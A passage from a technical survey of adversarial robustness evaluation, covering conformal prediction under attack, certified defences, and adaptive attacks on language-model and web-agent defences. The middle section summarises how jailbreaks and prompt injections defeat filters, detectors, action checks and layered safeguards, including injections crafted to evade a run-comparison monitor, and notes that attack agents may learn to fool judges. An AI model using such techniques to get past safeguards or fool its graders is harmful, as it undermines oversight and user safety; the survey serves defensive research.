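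It still doesn't fit every noisy pipeline. Suppose the pipeline draws one noisy copy and applies the threshold of 0.2. If the true label has a probability of 0.3 on every copy, the average is 0.3 and the label always enters. If the probability is 0.9 on half of the copies and 0.1 on the other half, the average is 0.5, but the label drops out half of the time. Lowering the average would lead the attack towards the harmless case. A better objective for this pipeline is to minimize a smooth estimate of how often the label enters:

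(1/m) Σᵢ sigmoid((p_y(x′ + δᵢ) − 0.2) / T)

### Calibrating on attacked data

The most direct defense is to attack the calibration images too. If the defender uses the same attack that the test images will face, the calibration and test images are exchangeable again and the original guarantee returns. This requires the defender to know the attack, which Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) acknowledge as a limitation of their work in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*.

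Qian and Xing studied how coverage changes when the attack budget the defender assumes in calibration, ε_cal, differs from the attacker's actual budget, ε_test. In their analysis, which holds approximately for small budgets, coverage rises with ε_cal and falls with ε_test. Coverage stays within any given tolerance, such as 88% to 92% for a 90% target, over some range of ε_test. A larger ε_cal shifts this range towards stronger attacks without widening it, and the range is narrower for more sensitive models.

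They tested this with calibration budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 and test budgets above and below them. Coverage moved in the predicted directions. The range of tolerable attacks also grew with the calibration budget, which does not follow from the theorem. All attacks in calibration and testing were single-step FGSM. PGD at the same budget would usually push the true label's score higher than FGSM had during calibration, so these results do not show that coverage would hold against PGD.

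A threshold loose enough to admit attacked true labels also admits more wrong ones, so the prediction sets grow. In Hu and Su's experiment, calibrating on attacked questions restored coverage to 90%, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A looser threshold also helps an attacker who only wants to enlarge the set. Qian and Xing found that adversarial training of the network makes the sets substantially smaller, which offsets part of this growth.

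### Networks with bounded sensitivity

Other methods offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack:

P(y ∈ C(x′)) ≥ 1 − α for any x′ within ε of x

They need a proven limit on how far an attacker can move a score. A function has a Lipschitz constant L if its output changes by at most L times the distance its input moves. Massena and colleagues use networks whose design keeps this constant small and known. If the score s has constant L, the defender returns every label for which

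s(x′, k) − Lε ≤ q

The guarantee holds because, with probability at least 1 − α, the true label's score on the clean image is at most q. The attack can raise that score by at most Lε, and the formula subtracts Lε, so the adjusted score is still at most q. In the running example, if Lε = 0.1, a label needs a probability of only 0.1, instead of 0.2, to enter the prediction set.

Each image takes a single pass through the network, with almost no extra computation. But the defender needs a network with a known and reasonably small constant, which rules out most existing models. Formal verification can bound the scores of an ordinary network, but the computation grows quadratically with the numbers of neurons and layers. Zargarbashi's group puts the budgets of both approaches at around 0.02 in L2 distance, about a tenth of what smoothing methods handle.

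Massena's group also offers an audit for users who want to keep small sets and accept some loss of coverage. It leaves the sets unchanged and calculates how low their coverage could fall under attack. Suppose a true label has a probability of 0.70 and needs 0.2 to stay in the set. The margin is 0.5, so no attack with a budget below 0.5/L can remove the label. Counting such cases on a separate evaluation set, with a small allowance for chance, gives a lower bound on coverage that holds at every budget simultaneously. Using separate data avoids an error similar to overfitting, which the group found had invalidated bounds of this kind in two earlier papers.

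None of these guarantees limits set size. A pipeline that returned every label would satisfy them all, so an evaluator still has to attack set size separately. For example, Hu and Su found that APS's coverage looked robust, but its sets contained nearly all four options on average, so there was almost nothing for an attack to remove.

### Guarantees from one noisy copy

Random smoothing can give a guarantee for any classifier, because adding noise limits how fast the average output can change. But earlier methods needed about 10,000 noisy copies of each image to produce reasonably small sets. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reduced this to about 150 on CIFAR-10. Its method, BinCP, counts how many noisy copies pass a threshold for each label, and includes the label if enough of them do.

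The later method, RCP1, uses one copy. It adds noise once to every calibration image and once to the test image, then runs split conformal prediction as usual, but with a stricter target. Let β be the probability, over the noise, that the set for a given clean image contains the true label. After a perturbation of L2 length r, this probability is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This bound is a convex function of β, so the average coverage over all images can't fall below the value of the formula at the average β.

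With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, for example, sets calibrated for 90% coverage keep at least 78% under attack. To keep 90%, the defender calibrates for

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + r/σ) = Φ(1.28 + 0.5) ≈ 96.3%

The table gives this calibration target for several radii and the average set sizes that Zargarbashi and colleagues measured for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The prediction sets in every row have guaranteed 90% coverage under attack.

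| L2 radius | Target, σ = 0.25 | Labels, σ = 0.25 | Target, σ = 0.5 | Labels, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 93.6% | 2.16 | 91.9% | 2.68 |
| 0.12 | 96.1% | 2.65 | 93.6% | 2.94 |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 4.18 | 96.3% | 3.74 |
| 0.37 | 99.7% | 10 | 97.8% | 4.50 |
| 0.50 | 99.95% | 10 | 98.9% | 5.30 |
| 0.75 | 99.999% | 10 | 99.7% | 10 |

More noise makes the prediction sets larger at small radii but keeps them informative at larger ones. The sets with all ten labels probably occur because the calibration set was too small. The experiments used about 205 calibration images, but a target of 99.7% requires around 350 or more. With fewer, the position in step 2 is past the end of the list.

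These radii are small compared with the usual L∞ budgets. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74. A guarantee at an L2 radius of 0.25 covers every L∞ attack only up to a budget of about 1.2/255. This may be why Qian and Xing found that an earlier smoothing method, built for L2 attacks, lost its coverage on CIFAR-100 at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

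On ImageNet, with a pipeline that removes the noise before classifying, RCP1 took under three minutes for 5,000 images. BinCP, with 128 copies per image, would take almost six hours to produce prediction sets of similar size.

In exchange, RCP1 ensures only that coverage is high on average over the noise, whereas earlier smoothing methods ensure that if the set for the clean image contains the true label, the set for the attacked image does too. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break this guarantee, so the pipeline must draw new noise for every query. Set sizes also vary more from one draw to the next, and someone who can submit the same image repeatedly may eventually get a set without the true label.

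In November 2026, the same group's *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) applied the idea to certificates for single labels. It replaces the usual proof for each image with a faster test, calibrated so that on average it approves an attacked image with a changed label at most 5% of the time. On ImageNet, at an L2 radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 network passes per image. The faster test certified 56% with 51 passes, 50 of which were used to choose the label. Running the full procedure only on the images that the test rejected raised the certified share to 72%, with an average of 829 passes per image.

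## Adaptive tests of language-model defences, and AI agents that design attacks

An attacker can change a pixel slightly along a gradient, but most words can't be changed by a small amount. Text attacks often have no perturbation budget either, since the attacker can write anything. The pipeline still resembles those described above. A language-model assistant may filter incoming text, use tools such as email or a browser, and check each action before it takes effect, so an attack has to work against all of these parts.

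Researchers mainly study two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for the user. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

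In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented new attacks on twelve existing defences. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues explain that researchers usually test such defences with a fixed set of known attack prompts, or with a general-purpose optimizer that has little computing power and no information about the defence.

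The group used four kinds of search. Gradient methods treat words as points in a continuous space and then convert the results back to real words, which makes these methods unreliable. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposes attacks and learns from their scores. A genetic search keeps the best candidates and uses a language model to vary them. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the group picked the method it expected to work best.

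| Defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known injections | 96% |
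| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Bypassed every time |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The rows can't be compared with each other, because the group largely kept each defence's original test. The group also checked the successful attacks by hand, since the models that usually grade such tests can be fooled.

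Attacks on the MELON defence succeeded more often when the attacker knew its design. MELON repeats the agent's run with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same action. A search that used no information about this check succeeded 76% of the time. With a full description of the defence, the search found injections that took effect only in the real run, and success rose to 95%. This is close to a joint attack, since the injection has to cause an action in one run and avoid causing it in the other.

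On a selected subset of cases, the genetic search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time, so the cases the search failed on were still vulnerable. The comparison pools hundreds of people against one algorithm, so it doesn't show that a typical person does better than the search.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks a lot of computation because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A defence that fails this test may still stop casual attackers, and the group considers detectors useful for that.

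### Refining an attack for each web-agent defence

A web agent clicks and types on websites for its user, and the pages it visits may contain an attacker's material. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 test pages in November 2026 for *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. Each page shows an ordinary-looking pop-up over a copy of a real website. The pop-up's button leads to a harmful download, a fake sign-in page or a request for permissions, but a screenshot doesn't show where the button leads. An attack succeeds only if the agent completes the harmful action before the defence intervenes.

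The first test used the same fixed pages for every defence. In the adaptive test, a language model received a plain description of the defence and revised the pop-up's wording and the page's appearance. It then used the defence's response to revise them again. The model had at most ten attempts per page, counting the original, and no access to the defence's code or parameters.

The table gives success rates for two types of agent. A browser-use agent receives a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields, while a computer-use agent receives only the screenshot.

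| Defence | What it does | Browser-use: fixed | Browser-use: adaptive | Computer-use: fixed | Computer-use: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 89.3% | | 92.0% | |
| WARD-2b | Classifies the page as safe or malicious | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | Looks for visual and verbal signs of injection | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | Asks a model whether each action fits the task | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
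| ICD | Shows the agent examples of caution | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Averaged over all the defences, the adaptive attack succeeded about 92% of the time for both types of agent. Most defences had already failed against the fixed pages, so adaptation made a difference mainly against the few that had seemed to work.

SnapGuard had looked best by far, but nearly all its alarms came from a measure of image complexity. Plain borders around the browser-use screenshots pushed most pages below its threshold. Smith and Gal's dropout detector had also seemed to work partly because it responded to an artefact of the test.

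DeAction withstood attacks best with the browser-use agent, but it also raised alarms there in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages, compared with 5 of 60 with the other agent.

The group also retrained WARD-2b on the attack pages, which cut the success rate to zero. But false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for computer-use agents and 76.7% for browser-use agents. The drop to zero is measured from the fixed-page success rates of 91.5% and 87.0%, not from an adaptive attack, so a new round of refinement against the retrained detector might succeed again.

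The main tests used a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as the agent, the attacker and DeAction's judge. The refined pages also worked on two other small models without further changes, with average success rates between 84% and 95%, so an attacker can develop pages against one agent and use them on another.

### Checking actions instead of text

Another family of defences restricts an agent's actions instead of trying to recognise malicious text. A program outside the model checks each action against a set of rules, so an agent permitted only to read a calendar can't send money, even if an injection causes it to try. Designers of several such systems have reported very low attack success rates, but mostly against fixed attacks.

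In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues proposed a protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. The attacker knows the rules and can try to optimize the wording against the check, disguise where data came from, persuade the user to approve an action, or find side channels. The evaluator measures successful attacks, completed tasks, requests for approval, and extra computation.

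Their first experiment covers only a small part of this. They tested one defence, Progent, with a small agent model, Qwen2.5-7B, and one handwritten adaptive attack. The attack targeted the language model in Progent that writes the rules and can loosen them during a task. The figures are success rates averaged over three runs.

| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
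|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the standard attack instead, so the 2.6% is better evidence about the new attack than about Progent. Choosing the stronger attack for each application gives an average of 4.8%. The workspace tasks lower every average without testing the defence, because the agent ignored those injections even when unprotected.

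Narisetty and colleagues suspect that wording meant to look harmless to the rule-writing model was also less persuasive to the agent. Joint attacks on images have the same problem when progress on one goal undoes progress on the other. The web-agent study handled this by retrying after each response, whereas Narisetty and colleagues used one fixed template.

The two studies therefore can't settle whether checking actions is safer than checking text. DeAction also checks actions, but its judge is a model that an attacker may be able to mislead. Progent applies its rules with ordinary code, which should be harder to get around. A better experiment would test Progent against an attack refined over many rounds, or one that causes harm using only permitted actions. Even a perfect action check would not stop an injection from making the agent write a misleading summary.

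Progent also lowered the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which bases its own security tools on this kind of defence, though they are open about the test's limits.

The measured success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Narisetty's group cites a test of Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, in which injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates would be about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The observed rates were lower, so some cases must have been much harder than others. Even so, the single-attempt rate greatly understates what a persistent attacker can do.

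### When another layer helps

Many operators place several safeguards around one model, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. For two layers that see the same inputs, the share of attacks that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that get past each layer and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each layer lets through 20%, the pair lets through 4% when the failures are independent, 12% when ρ is 0.5, and 20% when they always fail together.

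The formula assumes a fixed set of inputs, but an attacker who knows the stack will write new ones for it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, therefore attacked complete stacks as well as single layers. They used 100 harmful requests and seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old open model with weak safety training. Without safeguards, their genetic search succeeded 74% of the time.

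The table compares success against each stack with two figures from separate tests of its layers. One of these, the prediction, counts a request as a success only if it got past every layer in those tests.

| Stack | Strongest layer alone | Predicted | Attacked as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly check | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Two probes of the model's internal state | 73% | 67% | 75% |
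| Middle-layer probe and protective prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly check and voting over altered copies | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven layers | 3% | 2% | 2% |

No pair of layers did better than the stronger layer in that pair. Six layers together did better than the strongest of the six, but the improvement was less than half of that predicted from the separate tests.

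Chance could explain much of the gap, which Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions between the layers. The search is random, so a request that fails in one run may succeed in the next. Their repeated attacks on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. With that correlation and the 74% success rate, the formula predicts 67% for a "pair" of layers that do nothing, about what the separate tests predicted for three of the four real pairs.

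Four of the seven layers did almost nothing against these attacks, nearly always passing on the model's own response across 800 attack prompts. In one test, the likelihood filter, which rejects improbable sequences of words, blocked every prompt with a nonsensical suffix but none of the fluent ones. The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the adapted ones. Such layers add little protection against an attacker who can reword a request to get past them.

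Of the seven layers, only the guard model, a separate network that classifies requests and responses, cut attack success sharply, to 3%. Adding the other six lowered it to 2.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The system refused 8% of harmless requests without any safeguards, 26% with the guard alone and 83% with all seven layers.

The guard's 3% rate also depended on the attack. When a language model rewrote the requests, 19% got past the guard, even though this attack tried a median of 24 candidates per request and the genetic search tried 720. An extra layer is therefore worth adding only if it stops attacks that the rest of the stack would let through, and testing with one kind of attack isn't enough to show that.

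### Attacks on stated confidence

Some language-model pipelines also return a confidence score, which software can use for selective prediction. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four "fast decision" models from TypeSafe, OpenAI and Microsoft. These models choose an action and give its probability without writing out any reasoning.

The group built 1,440 small calculation tasks, each shown as a web page with buttons for the possible answers. The attacker controlled only a comment on the page, which gave either a false answer or a false interpretation of the data. The data needed for the right answer stayed visible.

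On clean pages, the models averaged 91.0% accuracy with a calibration error of 2.6%. At least one of the two comments led to the attacker's chosen answer in 81.2% of tasks. Calibration error rose to 36.7% with false answers and 36.1% with false interpretations.

A confidence threshold would have missed many of these errors. Among tasks that the model had solved on the clean page, wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 outnumbered less confident wrong answers in six of the eight combinations of model and comment type. The group had fixed the comments in advance and aimed them only at the answer, so an attack that also targeted the confidence might do more damage.

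A little reasoning helped in a smaller test of 48 tasks. OpenAI's Luna Decisions answered 38.5% of the attacked pages correctly. GPT-6 Luna, which has the same base model, answered 95.8% correctly after writing fewer than 30 words or word fragments of reasoning on average. It took 1.94 seconds, compared with 0.29 for Luna Decisions. The comments weren't adapted to the reasoning model, so the attack was oblivious.

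Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested underconfidence attacks, which search for small changes in wording that lower the percentage confidence a model states alongside its answer. Against GPT-4o, the stronger of two methods lowered the stated confidence on 47% of questions, by 12 percentage points on average.

The attacks often changed the answers too, but this effect is harder to attribute to the optimization because random words also changed many answers. In a test with Llama-3-8B, adding random words to the instructions changed 45% of the answers that had been correct, and optimized words changed 56%. Average confidence fell by only 0.3 points with the random words and by 10.3 with the optimized ones, so the optimization clearly affected confidence.

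### Agents that attack image defences

In several of these tests, a language model did part of the adapting by rewriting text in response to feedback, but people designed the search and decided what counted as success. Breaking an image defence the way Tramèr's group did by hand is more demanding, because the attacker has to understand unfamiliar code and write a working attack against it.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure whether AI agents can do this. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and got 51 implementations to run. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which implement published ideas in simple, readable code. The agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images.

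The benchmark counts a defence as broken when accuracy falls below half its value on clean images. This standard is fairly loose, since a drop from 90% to 44% is enough.

The agent works in four stages, and the preprint records how many of the 51 real defences got through each. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the results were:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
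| Make the whole pipeline differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Extend it to a working PGD attack | 11 |

The largest group of failures involved 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. None of the models broke any of these, because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version and so never began an attack. The benchmark therefore measures skill with old research software as well as skill at attacks.

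Later failures had more to do with adapting the attack. When the gradients didn't lead to adversarial examples, the agent never found the right fix. In one case it used a stand-in gradient for a non-differentiable step, as BPDA does, but took it from a simple sum of the pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction.

In the later conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the textbook-style defences and 37% of the real ones. Success on the textbook-style defences did not reliably predict success on the real ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 broke similar shares of the textbook-style defences (75% and 79%), but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real ones (30%, against 13%).

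Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do. In 2026, AI agents designed attack algorithms stronger than published ones.

Image defences suit this kind of automation because a program can check an attack's success by measuring the size of the changes and the accuracy on the altered images. Tests of jailbreaks often need another model to judge whether a response is harmful, and an agent rewarded for high scores may learn to fool the judge instead of breaking the defence. The early agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so designers could afford to run similar agents on their own defences before publishing them.

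## What a failed attack shows about robustness

If an attack on a pipeline finds no adversarial examples, either the pipeline is robust or the attack is too weak. A successful attack is easier to interpret because anyone can run the pipeline on the altered image and check the output.

An attack can only set an upper limit on robust accuracy. If it fools a model on 60 of 100 images, the model's robust accuracy on those images is at most 40%, and a better attack might lower that limit. Computing the exact value is rarely practical. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, note that this is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

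The limit gets tighter when the evaluator runs several attacks and keeps the worst result for each image. Suppose a second attack fools the model on 55 of the 100 images, and 40 of these are images that the first attack also fooled. Together the attacks fool 75, so robust accuracy is at most 25%, although neither attack alone brought it below 40%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends reporting this figure, which is

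meanₓ minₐ f(a(x))

where a(x) is the image that attack a produces from x, and f is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For a pipeline with rejection, f should be 0 only when the answer is both wrong and accepted.

### How much a failure should count

An invented example shows why the choice of attack matters so much. Suppose that one defence in five is robust and that no attack can break a robust one. A generic attack would expose 40% of the weak defences, and an adaptive attack would expose 90%. Starting with 100 defences:

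| Test | Robust defences left | Weak defences left | Chance that a survivor is robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Generic attack | 20 | 48 | 29% |
| Adaptive attack | 20 | 8 | 71% |

In general, if a share r of defences is robust and the attack exposes a share d of the weak ones, the chance that a survivor is robust is

r / (r + (1 − r)(1 − d))

The jump to 71% depends on the attack being able to expose 90% of weak defences. If there is an even chance that a bug makes the attack useless, it would expose only 45% of them on average, and surviving it would raise the chance of robustness to just 31%. The result also depends on the share of defences that are robust to begin with. If only one in twenty is robust, surviving a working adaptive attack raises the chance to about 34%.

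Running more attacks helps only if they fail on different defences. A second generic attack would raise the 29% to 41% if its misses were independent of the first attack's, but it would add nothing if both missed the same weak defences.

Calling an attack adaptive doesn't make d high. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences whose designers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet stronger attacks still broke all thirteen defences in their study. The thirteen weren't a random sample, but the group reported on every defence it initially selected.

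### Checking that an attack works

An evaluator who reports a failed attack should also show that the attack could have succeeded. The table gives some of the checks in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

| Check | Expected result | Likely problem otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the budget | Success never falls, and reaches 100% with no limit | A broken search |
| Compare many steps with a single step | Many steps do better | A bad step size or loss |
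| Double the number of steps | Success hardly changes | The attack stopped too early |
| Try random noise and attacks that need no gradients | The gradient attack does better on almost every image | Gradient masking |
| Try an oblivious attack | The adaptive attack does better | The wrong objective |
| Fix the pipeline's random choices | The attack succeeds | A fault unrelated to the randomness |
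| Remove the defence | The attack succeeds | A fault in the attack, or another component that blocks it |

Some of the evaluations described earlier would have failed these checks. Random noise did more damage than PGD to several of Carbone's Bayesian networks, and the adaptive attack on Progent did worse on average than the standard one.

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but some models have required a million. An evaluator can also inspect the gradients. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value. PGD had little effect until they divided the logits by a constant. Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automated this kind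 of debugging with six indicators that detect common failures in an attack's optimization.

With a joint attack, the evaluator can also check the effect of the rejection threshold, not only the budget. With the threshold removed, the attack should do at least as well as one that targets only the label. If it doesn't, the uncertainty term is probably interfering with the label change.

Passing every check still doesn't prove that an attack is strong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that some completely ineffective defences would probably satisfy its whole list, and that some of the strongest known defences don't meet every item.

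### Planting a weakness

These checks look for signs that something has gone wrong. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues proposed a more direct test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). They alter the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists within the budget, then run the original attack on it. For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Draw random points well inside the budget, and others exactly at its edge.
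2. Pass the clean image and all these points through the network, and record the features that reach its final layer.
3. Replace the final layer with a new one that has two classes, and train it until it separates the edge points from the rest without error.
4. Attack the altered network, starting from the clean image.

Every edge point is now a valid adversarial example. The rest of the network stays the same, so a defence that blocks gradients in its earlier layers still blocks them. The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann et al. set the pass mark at 0.95. They also run a random search with about as many tries as the attack, to see how hard the planted examples are to find.

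A defence with a detector needs two versions of the test, and a sound attack passes both. The regular version uses planted examples that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version, because the detector may rarely reject anything in the new task. The inverted version therefore uses planted examples that the detector rejects, and the attack has to find one of them.

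Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two:

- The attack on a defence by Sarkar and others found the planted example only 4% of the time. Its code had let the batch-normalization statistics change during the attack. Freezing them and increasing the steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect score. The corrected attack also cut the real defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.
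- The attack on a detector by Yang and others was oblivious, and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack fooled the classifier while imitating the features of a natural image. It scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. One was for EMPIR, the defence that takes a vote among three networks. Its designers had the attack push images away from the label the model predicted instead of the true label, so on some misclassified images the attack corrected the model's mistake. The planted test can't detect this error, because the altered network classifies every clean image correctly. For the other evaluation, the test was too easy, since random search found more than 75% of the planted examples.

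The test's difficulty has to be tuned for each defence. Zimmermann's group recommends starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If random search then does about as well, passing the test is little evidence that the attack is strong. PGD reduced one defence's accuracy to 32.32%, while an attack called FAB reduced it to 0.71%. As the test got harder, PGD succeeded less often, while FAB still succeeded every time.

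A useful attack can fail a test that is too hard, and four of the improved attacks scored below 0.95 even though they had broken the real defences. A low score is therefore a reason to distrust an attack's failures, but any defence it breaks should still be counted as broken.

The detector tests need only a decision to accept or reject, so an uncertainty threshold could replace the detector if the original network still computed the uncertainty. This would check whether a joint attack can satisfy both conditions on one image. It would not reproduce the usual link between a network's label and its confidence, because the label would come from the new final layer and the confidence from the old one.

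### AutoAttack and the RobustBench ranking

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack saves evaluators from tuning an attack for each defence. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that start with a step size of 2ε, halve it when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far. The other two are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, which searches at random without gradients. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier ones failed to fool the model, so an image counts towards the final accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

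One of the PGD versions uses cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio,

−(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

or a targeted variant of it. Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so large logits can't mask the gradient as they did for *Rethinking softmax cross-entropy*.

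Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but two models, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence, but don't claim that it is the best possible attack.

AutoAttack remains the usual choice. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) calls it widely accepted, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each. It uses AutoAttack by default and also accepts adaptive attacks.

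An adapted attack can change the ranking even among models that suit AutoAttack. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but PGD with a BPDA stand-in lowered this to 73.10%. That put it second to a model that kept 73.71% accuracy at 8/255. This model led the list in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. The same happened on the CIFAR-100 list, where MeanSparse fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, behind a model at 42.66%.

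RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, random steps or an optimization loop that runs for each input, because no standard attack is reliable against them. The rule on randomness excludes Monte Carlo dropout, though a deep ensemble could qualify.

The ranking also marks results that AutoAttack may have got wrong. One is for a *k-Winners Take All* network, where Square Attack lowered accuracy much more than the gradient attacks did, which suggests gradient masking. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 18.50%, and running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced it to 7.40%.

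Neither AutoAttack nor the ranking tests rejection or uncertainty. AutoAttack counts any wrong label as a success and moves on to the next image, even if the pipeline's threshold would have rejected the result. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes earlier criticism that AutoAttack's examples are easy to detect, so a detector that catches them may still miss examples from a joint attack.

### What a robust detector would imply

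Results for plain classifiers can help to judge a pipeline that rejects inputs. A pipeline is robust on an image at budget ε if it accepts the clean image and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that such a pipeline can be turned into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust on the same image at ε/2.

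Given an input x̂, the classifier returns the pipeline's label if the pipeline accepts x̂. Otherwise it searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the pipeline accepts, and returns that label. To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved a clean image x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. The search can't come up empty, because x itself is within reach and the pipeline accepts it. Any other input it might find, x′, is at most ε/2 from x̂ and so at most

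ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

from x. The pipeline labels every accepted input in that range correctly, so the classifier's answer is right.

This classifier is impractical because searching the whole region around an input is intractable for a neural network. But it needs no new training data, and Tramèr argues that data limits today's robust classifiers more than computation does. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images. A detector that implies a far better classifier than anyone has built is therefore suspicious.

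Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied the existence of a classifier more robust than the best known. The table below shows some of the CIFAR-10 results. The third column is an estimate based on the error rates each paper reported.

| Detector | Budget ε | Robust accuracy with detection at ε | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and others | 2.9 (L2) | at least 75% | 30% |
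| Raghuram and others | 4.0 (L2) | at least 56% | 10% |
| Lee and others | 20/255 (L∞) | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feinman and others | 2.7 (L2) | at least 43% | 36% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | 8/255 (L∞) | at least 66% | 79% |

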